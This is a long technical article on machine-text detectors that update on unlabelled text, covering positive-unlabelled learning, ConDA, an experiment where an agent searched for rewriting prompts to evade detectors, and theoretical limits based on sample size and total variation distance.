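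Training a model on a side task, such as predicting words, can also make it better at detecting machine-written text. For each task, one direction of adjustment to the model reduces the error fastest. Sun and colleagues prove that if the two directions are similar enough, a small step that improves the side task also improves classification. The proof covers only simple (convex and smooth) models, but the pattern also held for their neural network. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, accuracy improved more when the two directions agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

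The operator of a detector can't check this condition, because the best direction for classification depends on the true label. If a machine wrote a borderline text, the detector should give it a higher score, and if a person wrote it, a lower one. But the hidden-word task depends only on the words, so the update moves the score the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Whether the updates help overall depends on the connection between the two tasks that the encoder learned from the original labelled text, and a new humanizer could weaken that connection.

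This is why the PU proof doesn't carry over to test-time training. The proof compares the pool with known human text, and a classifier that accepts rewritten text as human scores worse on that comparison. In test-time training, the model can accept rewritten text without penalty as long as it predicts the hidden words well.

A side task can also be uninformative. With Sun and colleagues' rotation task, updating raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but made no difference on aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane pictures had black borders that revealed the rotation, and even people often can't tell which way up a plane in the sky should be. The equivalent for text would be a humanizer whose output is so predictable that the model can fill in the hidden words without learning anything new.

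When each update builds on the last, mistakes can accumulate. *CTTA-T* (2025), a study of text classifiers that adapt to one shift after another, warns that these errors grow as the text keeps changing and can eventually make a model collapse. PU learning has some protection against this because the operator can retrain every time from the same starting model and the same collection of human-written text.

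### Making new text look like old text

*ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), the domain-adaptation method mentioned earlier, starts with labelled text from one language model and unlabelled text from another, with human writing mixed into both. It trains an encoder to represent the two collections in similar ways, so that a classifier that works on the labelled collection will also work on the unlabelled one.

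Training reduces three kinds of loss at once. The classification loss measures mistakes on the labelled texts, both as they are and after a program has replaced some words with synonyms. The contrastive loss pulls each text's representation towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from the other texts in the batch. The third loss is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two collections as a whole. The total is

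loss = (1 − λ₁)/2 × classification + λ₁/2 × contrastive + λ₂ × MMD,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer chooses.

This often works very well. On news articles, a detector trained on text from the model GROVER had an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 22 out of 100 on text from another model, CTRL. ConDA raised the score to 99. Of the 30 pairs of models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried, 25 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. For example, ConDA lowered the score from 87 to 82 when the detector was trained on GPT-2 text and tested on GPT-3 text.

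Nothing in the method rules out such losses, because the MMD compares whole collections and ignores who wrote each text. When the two collections contain different shares of machine text, matching them can make the detector wrongly flag much of the human text. Suppose half of the labelled texts are machine-written but only 10% of the pool is. If training made the two collections look exactly alike, half of the pool would end up where the labelled machine texts are. At least 40% of the pool would then be human text that the detector flags. The classification and contrastive losses may stop training from going that far, but the MMD still pushes in that direction. In PU learning, by contrast, a detector that wrongly flags human text in the pool would also flag known human text, provided the two are alike, and the rule forbids that.

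ConDA worked well for Ren and colleagues when it used DistilBERT as the encoder and dropped random words instead of replacing them with synonyms. But half of the text in their pool was machine-written. An operator whose pool is mostly human-written would have to give the labelled collection the same mix, and so would need to estimate the human share.

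## How well did an updating detector do against repeated rewriting?

Ren and colleagues tested this with a three-round game between an AI agent and several detectors. In each round, the agent searched for a rewriting prompt that would get machine text past the latest release of a detector. The researchers then measured how much of the newly rewritten text a fixed detector and an updating detector each caught.

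### How the game worked

The human texts were 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2020, all from the online archive arXiv. The researchers used 4,000 as labelled examples, put 4,000 in the unlabelled pool and kept 2,000 for testing. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote a naive version of each abstract by summarising it and then writing a new abstract from the summary. The same model did the rewriting, using whatever prompt the agent had found.

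The researchers' own detectors classified single sentences. A sentence contains much less evidence than an abstract, but a detector that received whole abstracts could have done well just by checking their length, since the naive abstracts averaged 14 sentences and the human ones 7. Machine text made up 75% of the sentences in the pool and half of those in the test.

Before each round, the fixed detector trained on labelled examples of the machine text from earlier rounds, then classified the new rewrites without having trained on any of them. The updating detector's pool contained the new rewrites, unlabelled, and the output of earlier prompts in equal shares. While the agent searched, the updating detector stayed frozen at its previous release, which affects what we can conclude from the results about an attacker who plans ahead.

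### Three rounds of rewriting

In the first round, the agent targeted Pangram. Pangram's recall fell from 96% on naive AI text to 27% on the rewritten text, counting a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a detection. Ren and colleagues' own fixed detector also did badly, even though the agent hadn't targeted it. The updating detector caught 93.3% of the sentences that the same prompt produced.

An earlier version of the paper reported similar figures of 94.7% and 24.1% for Pangram and 90.5% for the updating detector. The researchers' data include one prompt that beat Pangram 3.2 and another that beat Pangram 3.3.2. The agent therefore succeeded against two successive releases, and the newer one was considerably better at detecting text from recent language models.

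The researchers left Pangram out of the later rounds because they couldn't retrain it. From then on, the agent attacked their own detectors, with a separate prompt for each. These are the results of the third and last round:

| | AI recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 49.2% | 69.3% |
| Updating detector | 99.0% | 94.4% |

Out of 1,000 rewritten sentences, the fixed detector would miss about 508 and the updating detector about 10. The figures imply that each detector wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, so the updating detector didn't catch more rewrites by flagging more text of every kind.

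The fixed detector's result depends heavily on which prompt the agent finds. In the earlier version of the paper, its recall in the last round was 30.8%, whereas the updating detector's was 99.0% in both versions. The agent also had no reason to push the fixed detector's recall much lower, because Ren and colleagues counted a detector as beaten once it gave the rewritten abstracts, on average, at least a 50% chance of being human. A more persistent attacker might have lowered recall further.

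Labelled retraining did make the agent's work harder. The agent needed 10 candidate prompts to beat Pangram in the first round, then 15 and 35 to beat Ren and colleagues' own fixed detectors in the second and third. These counts are a rough guide at best, because the first is for a different detector from the other two and the researchers had to change how they instructed the agent along the way. Still, 35 prompts is a small number for a program that writes and tests them automatically, so labelled retraining delays the attacker somewhat with each release but doesn't stop it.

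The clearest evidence for updating comes from comparing the detector before and after retraining. Its frozen release, which had no access to the current rewrites, could be beaten like the fixed detectors. After Ren and colleagues added those rewrites to the pool and retrained it, the detector caught nearly all of them. The learning method had not changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the new unlabelled text.

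### Did the rewritten text still say the same thing?

A prompt could evade a detector by producing text that nobody would want to submit. The text might omit most of the content, include invented results, or repeat the human original. Ren and colleagues checked for all three.

For the first two, they had GPT 5.5 score every machine version of 100 human abstracts for added and missing information. They compared rewritten text with the naive version it came from, and naive text with the human original. The rewriting prompts generally preserved the content well. The scores were only weakly related to the detectors' verdicts, so the rewrites that passed weren't just the ones that had lost the most information.

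The exception was the third-round prompt aimed at the updating detector, which added and omitted information more often than the others. Its rewrites also shared fewer words with the human abstracts. The median rewrite contained 38% of the words in the human abstract, compared with 55% for the prompt aimed at the fixed detector and 70% for naive AI text. The attacker may therefore have had to give up more of the original content to evade the updating detector's last release, although one prompt is too little to establish a pattern.

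The agent's prompts worked without restoring the human wording. The longest word-for-word match between a rewrite and the human abstract was typically three or four tokens (words or parts of words), compared with five for naive AI text. Across 10,000 rewrites for each of six prompts, no match was longer than 20 tokens.

Ren and colleagues also had GPT 5.5 label sentences for hundreds of style and content features, and used the labels to distinguish naive text from the rewrites that beat Pangram 3.3.2. Style features gave an AUC of 0.85 and content features 0.69, so the prompt had mainly changed the style, as a humanizer should. However, all these labels and scores came from a language model, and an expert reader might notice errors in a rewritten abstract that GPT 5.5 missed.

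### How fair was the comparison?

Pangram's 27% and the updating detector's 93.3% aren't directly comparable. The agent developed its prompt against Pangram, not the updating detector. The updating detector had also trained on unlabelled text from that same prompt, while Pangram had only what it learned before release. Training on such text is the point of the method, but it means that 93.3% is the detection rate after the update. The detector would catch a smaller share of the rewrites that arrive before the operator has collected enough to train on.

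Pangram classified whole abstracts, because Ren and colleagues considered single sentences too short for it to be reliable. The longer texts should have helped Pangram by providing more evidence, but the thresholds favoured the updating detector. Pangram's figures from the earlier version of the experiment imply that it correctly classified more than 99% of human abstracts, while the updating detector in the last round correctly classified only about 90% of human sentences. An operator who wanted Pangram's low rate of false accusations would have to raise the updating detector's threshold, which would lower its AI recall. Every result uses a threshold of 0.5, so the size of that drop is unknown.

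Pangram was otherwise a hard detector to evade. Jabarian and Imas found that it was the only one of the four detectors they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much ability to detect machine text, and that it remained effective against StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. In *DAMAGE*, a study by Pangram's own staff, GPTZero caught 35% of humanized text and Binoculars 30%, according to the table reproduced in *one pager brief on pangram labs*. StealthGPT was a finished product, while the agent revised its prompts in response to Pangram's output, so Jabarian and Imas's result is compatible with the agent's success.

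The subject matter may have made detection harder for Pangram, though. Scientific writing was the hardest category in Epoch AI's test of style imitation. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages that Gemini wrote, whereas no detector missed more than 5% of the imitations in fiction. An attack on news articles or stories might have left Pangram's recall above 27%.

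For these reasons, the third round gives a better comparison. Both detectors used the same small language model, classified sentences, and faced a prompt aimed at their own previous release. However, they weren't tested on the same texts. The agent wrote a separate prompt for each detector, so part of the gap could be due to one prompt being better than the other. Comparing the updating detector before and after its update avoids this problem, and that improvement was also large.

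The bigger doubts are about how well the result would carry over to a detector in real use. Three-quarters of the sentences in the pool were machine-generated, all by one language model from a handful of prompts, which gives rewritten text an unusually clear shared style. A university's pool might be mostly human text, with essays on hundreds of subjects and the output of dozens of humanizers applied to different models. The human text in the experimental pool also came from the same archive and year as the labelled human text, which is the most favourable case for the detector. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test several kinds of shift at once. The evidence for updating text detectors also comes mainly from this one group, although it has published its code, so others can repeat the experiment with a different attacker or a more realistic pool.

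### New language models

Ren and colleagues also tested detectors on unaltered text from language models that the detectors hadn't trained on. They had each of several models write versions of 2,500 abstracts from 2020. In this experiment, the fixed detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of gpt-oss-120b's sentences.

When unlabelled text from the new model made up half of their pool, updating detectors caught more than 90% of that model's sentences. This was close to or better than the result for a fixed detector trained on labelled text from the same model. PNU learning, a variant that also used labelled text from an older model, did well too. An updating detector could also learn to recognise several models at once from a mixed pool.

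Fixed detectors carried over better between five Gemini models, which write more alike. Updating therefore helps most when a new model writes very differently from the old ones. But developers can't count on new models being that similar. *EvoBench* tested 14 detection methods on 29 versions of models from seven families, including updated and fine-tuned ones, and all 14 had trouble with the changes. Sandhan and colleagues present their results as evidence that nobody can build a universal detector.

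Detectors that need no training can also fail. Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known example, uses a language model to measure how typical each word choice is of machine writing. Ren and colleagues found that it worked poorly on single sentences. On whole abstracts, it reliably detected the writing of some models, including Llama 3.3, but its AUC for GPT 5.5 was below 0.5, so it tended to rate the machine abstracts as more human than the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT relies on an assumption about how machines write, and GPT 5.5 apparently doesn't fit it. An updating detector can drop such an assumption when the texts in the pool don't fit it.

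### The RAID benchmark

The tests on RAID cover more kinds of writing. For each kind of change, the fixed detector trained on 20,000 labelled machine texts from before the change, while the updating detector's pool contained only 3,646 unlabelled ones from after it. Their AI recall was as follows:

| What changed after training | Fixed detector | Updating detector |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 60% | 100% |
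| Paraphrasing by a language model | 98% | 98% |
| Nine other alterations | 98–99% | 93–97% |
| A different language model (average of 12 pairs) | 68% | 98% |
| Machine text generated with a penalty on repetition | 80% | 98% |
| Machine text generated with more random word choice | 95% | 93% |
| Nothing (same language model) | 99–100% | 97–99% |

Updating helped a great deal where the fixed detector failed, but lowered performance by a few percentage points where it was already doing well. The updating detector's AUC was also lower, by 0.01 or 0.02, on eight of the nine other alterations, which include misspellings, synonyms and extra spaces, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the loss. The loss is roughly what comes from learning without labels from a smaller set of machine texts. A detector that combines labelled machine text with the pool might avoid it.

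The result for look-alike characters, which come from other alphabets and are hard to tell from ordinary letters, is less impressive than it appears. The fixed detector's recall on them ranged from 10% to 100% over five runs of the same training procedure, so the average of 60% is a rough figure. An operator could also deal with much of this problem by replacing unusual characters before running any detector, as Ren and colleagues did in their arXiv experiments.

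The tests with different language models are stronger evidence, because cleaning the text wouldn't help there. A detector trained on one model, MPT, caught 42% of the text from MPT-chat, a version of the same model tuned for conversation. The updating detector caught 99%. (RAID also has tests in which the subject matter changes, but AI recall is uninformative there, because both detectors flagged nearly all the machine text and much of the human text with it.)

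RAID's alterations are fixed, though. An attacker who replaces letters with look-alikes doesn't switch to another method when the detector starts catching the altered text. This limits what the benchmark can add to the results of the three-round game, in which the agent could at least respond to each new release.

### Other ways of updating

Ren and colleagues also had good results with test-time training and ConDA, but in favourable conditions. In the test-time training experiment, every batch had the same even mix of human and rewritten text. Real submissions would arrive unevenly, and many batches would contain no rewritten text. The size of the updates is also a concern. For sentences, the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, was 0.01, a thousand times higher than in the original training. Updates this large can quickly adapt a detector or damage it, and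 an operator without labels would find it hard to tell which was happening. Unlike the agent in the main game, no attacker had a chance to respond to the updated model.

ConDA used the same training and test sets as PNU learning. It did poorly on models outside its pool, which suggests that it learned only about one particular source. Positive-unlabelled learning probably has the same limit, since the agent easily beat a release that had no current rewrites in its pool.

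PU learning, PNU learning, test-time training and ConDA all did well when they had access to unlabelled text of the kind they would face. Because they use that text in very different ways, access to current text seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, at least when the pool contains as much machine text as these pools did.

### Deepfake detection

Researchers have also tried updating without labels on deepfakes, which are computer-generated or altered images or videos of people. Some image generators leave a faint, regular pattern that a detector can learn to recognise, but blurring or resizing the image can hide it. *Think Twice Before Adaptation* (Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2A, a method for detectors that encounter such changes after release.

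T2A starts from Tent's approach of making the model's predictions more confident, and adds a safeguard against confident mistakes. For each image, it uses the detector's prediction as a provisional label and sometimes reverses that label at random, more often when the detector is less confident. If the detector is 90% sure that a face is fake, the label becomes "real" one time in ten. Training on these labels makes the detector less likely to become overconfident in its first prediction. T2A also gives more weight to uncertain images, and updates more of the model than Tent does.

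Nguyen-Le and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of deepfakes and tested it on images from the same collection after blurring, resizing, or changes to contrast or colour saturation, none of which had been used in training. The detector's average AUC was 0.852 without adaptation and 0.881 with T2A. Tent, an older and simpler method, reached 0.8808, so T2A's added complexity contributed almost nothing in this test. Another method, LAME, lowered the AUC to 0.785.

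T2A had a clearer advantage over Tent on some of the six other collections, which also had new faces and forgery methods. But the gains over no adaptation were uneven. AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.675 on CelebDF-v1, but only from 0.559 to 0.573 on FaceShifter, where AUC was still not much better than guessing. On a third collection, AUC rose from 0.557 to 0.644 while accuracy fell from 83% to 76%. Results also depended on the original detector. When Nguyen-Le and colleagues applied T2A to a different detector, its AUC on CelebDF-v2 fell from 0.549 to 0.435.

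These gains are much smaller than those of the updating text detectors. One likely reason is that T2A, unlike PU learning, has no trusted set of real examples to compare incoming data with. It learns only from the detector's own verdicts, and reversing some of them at random doesn't show which ones are wrong. It also works with batches of 32 images, whereas the text detectors could look for patterns across thousands of sentences.

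Nguyen-Le and colleagues present these image operations as something an adversary might do, but they chose them in advance and did not change the images in response to the adapted detector. The deepfake results are therefore closer to the RAID tests than to the three-round game. They suggest that a detector can recover some of its accuracy without labels after an unfamiliar change, but they do not show how it would do against a forger who kept changing the images in response.

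## How much attack text must the unlabelled pool contain?

Most operators receive far less machine text than the pool in the three-round game contained, and a new humanizer would account for only a small part of the machine text they receive. Ren and colleagues also measured how recall changed with the amount of rewritten text in the pool.

The experiment began with a fixed number of naive AI sentences and gradually added sentences from the first round's rewriting prompt. Recall on the rewritten text rose quickly and approached the detector's recall on naive AI text. Recall on naive AI text stayed high even as that text's share of the pool shrank.

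A second analysis varied the amounts of both naive and rewritten machine text, adding between 0 and 15,000 such sentences to a pool of 5,000 human ones, with a closer look at the range up to 2,500. A small amount of each kind was enough for the adaptive detector to detect that kind much better than a fixed detector could.

These amounts are small only compared with a pool full of machine text. If the pool contains no naive AI text, 15,000 rewritten sentences make up 75% of it, 2,500 make up a third, and 500 make up 9%. A 1% share would be about 50 sentences, or four to seven abstracts. The curves are weak evidence about a pool that is 99% human, because 50 sentences falls at the very edge of even the close-up plot.

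The training method could also work poorly on such a pool, because it needs an estimate of the human share. If 1% of the pool were machine text, an operator who overestimated the human share by 0.8 percentage points would train as if only 0.2% of it were machine text.

### Why a small share can be enough

In principle, a detector can learn from rewritten text even when it makes up very little of the pool. Positive-unlabelled learning rewards the detector for flagging kinds of text that are common in the pool but missing from known human writing. Rewritten text therefore has to outnumber only the human texts in the same region, meaning the set of texts that share some combination of features.

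For example, an operator might have 4,000 labelled human texts, none of which falls in a certain region. People may still occasionally write texts that fall there. If a share p of human writing falls in the region, the chance that 4,000 random human texts all miss it is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.075%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the region contains less than 0.075% of human writing. In a pool of 20,000 texts, that is at most about 15 human texts.

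Now suppose that 1% of the pool is rewritten text and all of it falls in this region. The region contains 200 rewritten texts and about 15 human ones at most, so at least 93% of its texts are machine-written. Chance might push the human count into the twenties, but nowhere near 200. The thousands of human texts elsewhere in the pool don't affect this percentage.

With an attack share of 0.05%, the region would contain only 10 rewritten texts. Human writing alone could account for that many, so the count wouldn't show that there had been an attack. A larger pool would have the same problem, since a pool of 200,000 would contain 100 rewritten texts in the region and possibly 150 human ones. More labelled human text would help, because if none of 40,000 labelled human texts fell in the region, the operator could expect at most 1.5 human texts there in the original pool of 20,000, and 10 would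 stand out.

This calculation assumes the operator already knew where to look. A detector that searches many regions will find some that contain no labelled human text by chance. If 1,000 regions each contain 0.075% of human writing, about 50 of them will contain none of the 4,000 labelled texts, and a detector that flags everything in those 50 will wrongly flag 3.75% of human texts. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 regions at once, the operator has to allow for about 50 human texts in each region instead of 15. With that allowance, 30 rewritten texts would no longer stand out, though the 200 still would.

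### How the requirement grows

A neural network can separate texts in far too many ways for anyone to count regions, so the theory uses the VC dimension, d, instead. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David work out how many texts a learner needs. Suppose that some available classifier makes no mistakes and that the labelled human texts are a random sample of human writing. To get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the human collection and the pool each to contain on the order of

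(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

texts. This result goes back to Liu and colleagues. Mansouri and Ben-David add lower bounds, which show how much text any method needs in the worst case. For labelled human text, the minimum is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, so there is little room for improvement. For the pool, the lower bound replaces d with the "claw number", which is never larger than d. It is the largest number of texts that the classifiers can single out, in any combination, from some set of any size while passing all the others.

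Smaller attack shares require more data because ε measures errors over the whole pool. If 1% of the pool is rewritten, a detector that misses every rewritten text has an error rate of just 1%. To guarantee that it catches 90% of them, the operator needs an ε of 0.1%. At an attack share of 10%, an ε of 1% is enough. If the attack share falls by a factor of ten, the pool and the human collection therefore both have to be roughly ten times as large. The number of rewritten texts in the pool stays about the same, apart from the effect of the logarithm.

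An outdated human collection raises the requirement further. If some kinds of human writing are ten times rarer in the collection than in the pool, the operator needs about ten times as many labelled texts. If no classifier is perfect, the requirement grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1%, that means a thousand times as much text. Mansouri and Ben-David prove this for a pool that the operator knows to be half human.

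When no classifier is perfect and the human share is unknown, extra text may not be enough. Without further assumptions, the detector's error in a pool that is 90% human can be nine times that of the best available classifier. If the best classifier's error is 0.2%, the detector's could be 1.8%, which is more than the attack share in the example.

None of these formulas gives an operator a usable number. They leave out constants, and a neural network's VC dimension is so large that taking the formulas literally would probably require far more text than Ren and colleagues used. They also cover the worst case, in which the machine texts share no simple pattern, and real machine text is usually easier than that.

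### Do machine texts resemble one another?

The counting example works because all 200 rewritten texts fall in the same region. If each fell in a different region, none would stand out. Ren and colleagues therefore limit their argument for updating to cases where new models and humanizers produce reasonably homogeneous text.

They connect this homogeneity with research on algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that when many decision-makers use the same scoring rule, their failures coincide, which can leave society worse off than if each had used a noisier rule of their own. (Manish Raghavan is also one of Ren's co-authors.)

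Copies of a language model make similar mistakes too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured whether models got the same forecasting questions wrong. Errors had an average correlation of ρ = 0.68 between runs of the same model. Ten copies with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, using the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) for N forecasters. This is indirect evidence about detection, since models could make the same mistakes in quite different prose.

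Studies of the writing itself are more relevant. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that model-written book reviews covered a much narrower range of opinion than human-written ones and were overwhelmingly positive. Changing the prompt or the randomness of word choice did little to widen the range. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models repeated themselves on open-ended requests and that different models gave similar answers, with average similarity scores of 71% to 82% between pairs of models.

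*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended this work to 23 models and 13 languages. In its plot of the answers by meaning, the machine answers formed dense clumps, while the human answers were spread thinly over the same area. An operator can tell from such a clump that machine text is present, but to flag the right texts, the detector still needs some feature that separates the machine texts from the human texts nearby.

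Researchers still disagree about how homogeneous machine text is. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and their answers formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested eleven other topics and argues that the example doesn't hold up and that the original comparison set too low a bar for calling answers homogeneous. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Raghavan, Nikhil Garg and Nathanael Jo found that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish when the analyst changes the baseline or the set of models and questions.

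An operator has less trouble choosing a baseline, because known human writing provides one. The operator needs to know whether a particular humanizer's output is concentrated where human writing is sparse, not whether machines agree more than they ideally should. Ren and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They converted sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning and style, then projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Human text, naive AI text and text from the prompt that beat Pangram 3.3.2 formed three largely separate clusters. But they fitted the map to the same 5,000 sentences per source that it displays, which tends to exaggerate the separation, and all the rewritten text came from one prompt and one model.

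### Many humanizers at once

A real pool may contain the output of many humanizers. If the 200 rewritten texts in the earlier pool of 20,000 came from 20 humanizers with nothing in common, each humanizer's region would contain 10 texts, fewer than the 15 that human writing could account for. The operator couldn't recognise any of the humanizers, even though the attack share would still be 1%.

More traffic alone doesn't solve this problem. In a pool of 400,000 texts, each humanizer would contribute 200, but with only 4,000 labelled human texts, the operator would have to allow for 300 human texts in each region. Reducing that allowance to 15 again would require about 80,000 labelled human texts. Verified recent human writing is expensive, so the supply of labelled human text could be a tighter limit than the supply of rewritten text.

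Ren and colleagues mixed the output of several prompts in the later rounds, and recall stayed high, but each prompt probably contributed thousands of sentences.

Twenty real humanizers, however, would probably have something in common. If several use the same underlying model or training method, their texts may fall within a broader shared region and be numerous enough together to stand out. The detector in *DAMAGE* caught most of the output of a humanizer it had never trained on, which suggests that humanizers do share features. The 20 separate regions are therefore close to the worst case for accidental dilution, although attackers could also submit decoys to hide a cluster on purpose.

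### The delay before a new humanizer is learned

Texts from a new humanizer can keep passing until the pool contains enough of them and the operator updates the detector. How long this takes depends on the volume of traffic, the humanizer's share of it and the time between updates. If the operator receives N texts a day, a share q of them comes from the new humanizer, the detector needs m examples, and updates happen every T days, then

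average delay ≈ m/(N·q) + T/2.

The first term is the time it takes to collect the examples, and the second is the average wait for the next update. The formula leaves out retraining time, which is short by comparison.

The next table illustrates another hypothetical case, in which the detector needs 200 examples, the new humanizer produces 1% of submissions, the operator updates daily, and the old detector misses all the new text.

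| | School | University | Large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts a day | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rewritten texts a day | 1 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Time to collect 200 | 200 days | 4 days | 29 minutes |
| Rewritten texts that pass before the update | about 200 | 225 | 5,200 |

The school would need more than a typical school year to collect enough examples, so updating more often would make almost no difference. The platform has enough within half an hour, so nearly all its delay comes from the update schedule. Hourly updates would cut the number of texts that pass from 5,200 to about 400. Even with daily updates, the platform would respond in far less than the 69 days between GPT-5.4 and Pangram 3.3.

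A school could join a larger pool by using a commercial detector that updates on all its customers' texts, but the larger pool could hide a local pattern. If 10 students in a class of 30 start using the same new app, their essays make up a third of the class's submissions but only 0.001% of a pool of a million.

Old text in the pool has a similar effect. Suppose the school's pool covers the last 200 days, or 20,000 texts, and a new humanizer has produced 1% of submissions for the last ten days. Its 10 texts make up 0.05% of the pool, too few to stand out. In a pool that covers only those ten days, they make up 1%, and the operator would expect fewer than one human text in the same region. The ten-day pool makes the new humanizer easier to notice but leaves only 1,000 texts for training a neural network.

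Updating on a continuous stream doesn't remove the delay either. If 1% of sentences were rewritten and arrived at random, 53% of batches of 64 would contain no rewritten sentences, so many updates would adapt the model only to human and naive AI text.

Some operators can avoid giving early users an advantage by delaying their verdicts. A university that receives all its essays at a deadline could update the detector on all of them before classifying any. A website that returns a verdict within seconds can't do this, though it could recheck old texts after an update.

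Waiting works only if enough similar texts eventually arrive. A student who uses a private prompt for ten essays may never supply enough for the detector to learn from, unless the prompt produces a style that other people's rewrites share.

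## Does rewritten machine text stay distinguishable from human writing?

An updating detector can only learn differences that exist between a humanizer's output and human writing. If rewriting brought machine text close enough to human text, the positive-unlabelled proof's assumption that the two are separable would fail, and a bigger pool or more frequent updates wouldn't help.

### The limit on any detector

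Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose that every text is plain, mixed or ornate in style, in these proportions:

| | Human text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Ornate | 20% | 50% |

For any set S of texts, let H(S) be the share of human texts that fall in S, and G(S) the share of rewritten texts that do. TV is the largest gap between the two shares that any choice of S can produce:

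TV = max |H(S) − G(S)|.

Here the set of plain texts gives the largest gap. It contains 50% of human texts and 20% of rewritten ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3.

A detector that has only style to go on might pass plain and mixed texts and flag ornate ones. Its human recall is then 80% and its AI recall 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. No other rule does better. Ren and colleagues prove in Observation 2.1 that balanced accuracy can never exceed (1 + TV)/2. Let S be the set of texts that a detector passes as human. Its human recall is H(S) and its AI recall is 1 − G(S), so

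balanced accuracy = ½·H(S) + ½·(1 − G(S)) = ½ + ½·(H(S) − G(S)).

By definition, H(S) − G(S) is at most TV, which completes the proof.

The proof applies however the detector arrived at S. An update can improve S until it is the best possible set, but it can't change the two distributions. In the example, even a detector with perfect knowledge of both would have a balanced accuracy of only 65%.

The limit is stricter when an operator has to avoid false accusations, because a detector's recall on AI text can't exceed its false-positive rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. With false positives held to 1%, a TV of 0.3 allows a recall of at most 31%, and a recall of 90% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Machine text can therefore defeat a detector used to accuse people without matching human text exactly.

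### One text or many

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used a related limit to argue that detection will become less reliable as language models improve. They proved that for any detector,

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.875. At 0.2, it is 0.68.

The formula holds for any two distributions, but the prediction also depends on the assumption that text from more advanced models has a smaller TV from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV is very hard to measure, and they offer little evidence for the assumption. In one experiment, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens, and larger networks came closer. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To make the calculation manageable, they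 sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger, but grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the true TV could be much higher.

GPT-2 also came out before companies routinely trained models to follow instructions, and that training seems to make a model's writing less human. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from models without this training as human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions of those models.

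Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* by applying the same limit to several texts at once. A detector's operator often has more than one text from a source, such as all the posts from a social media account. Unless the human and machine distributions are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of n human texts and n machine texts approaches 1 as n grows.

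For example, suppose a phrase appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of rewritten ones, and the texts don't otherwise differ. TV is 0.1, so a detector that judges one text can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 55%. If the operator has several texts from one source, they can flag the source when more than half of its texts contain the phrase. The next table shows the resulting accuracy for this case and for one where the phrase appears in 35% of human texts and 65% of rewritten ones.

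| Texts from one source | Accuracy at TV 0.1 | Accuracy at TV 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 59% | 76% |
| 25 | 69% | 94% |
| 101 | 84% | over 99% |
| 271 | 95% | over 99% |

For small differences like these, the number of texts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², as in Chakraborty and colleagues' result. Fewer texts are enough if some rewritten texts contain something that people never write. If 10% of them did, TV would again be 0.1, but 29 texts from each source would be enough to identify 95% of the sources that used the humanizer, with no false accusations.

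These figures assume that the texts are independent, so that each one provides new evidence. Several essays by one student on one subject share vocabulary and habits, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts and find that detection is still possible but requires more texts. How many more depends on how closely related the texts are.

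The calculation also assumes that each source's text is either all human-written or all machine-written. If a student humanizes only one essay in ten, the TV between that student's work and fully human work is a tenth as large, 0.01 instead of 0.1. The operator would then need about 100 times as many essays, which is more than any student will write.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. When a simple word-based classifier received two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise AUC to only about 0.81 if the classifier's scores were normally distributed. One possible explanation is that the same text appeared in more than one pair, since the researchers built the pairs from a fixed set of texts.

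*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, criticises Sadasivan and colleagues' conclusion as too pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. The objection is fair for an account with hundreds of posts, but a teacher with one essay still faces the limit for a single text.

### What current rewriting leaves behind

A detector's failure doesn't prove that TV is small, since a different detector might succeed. A detector's success does prove that TV is large, because the limit on balanced accuracy can be turned around:

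TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

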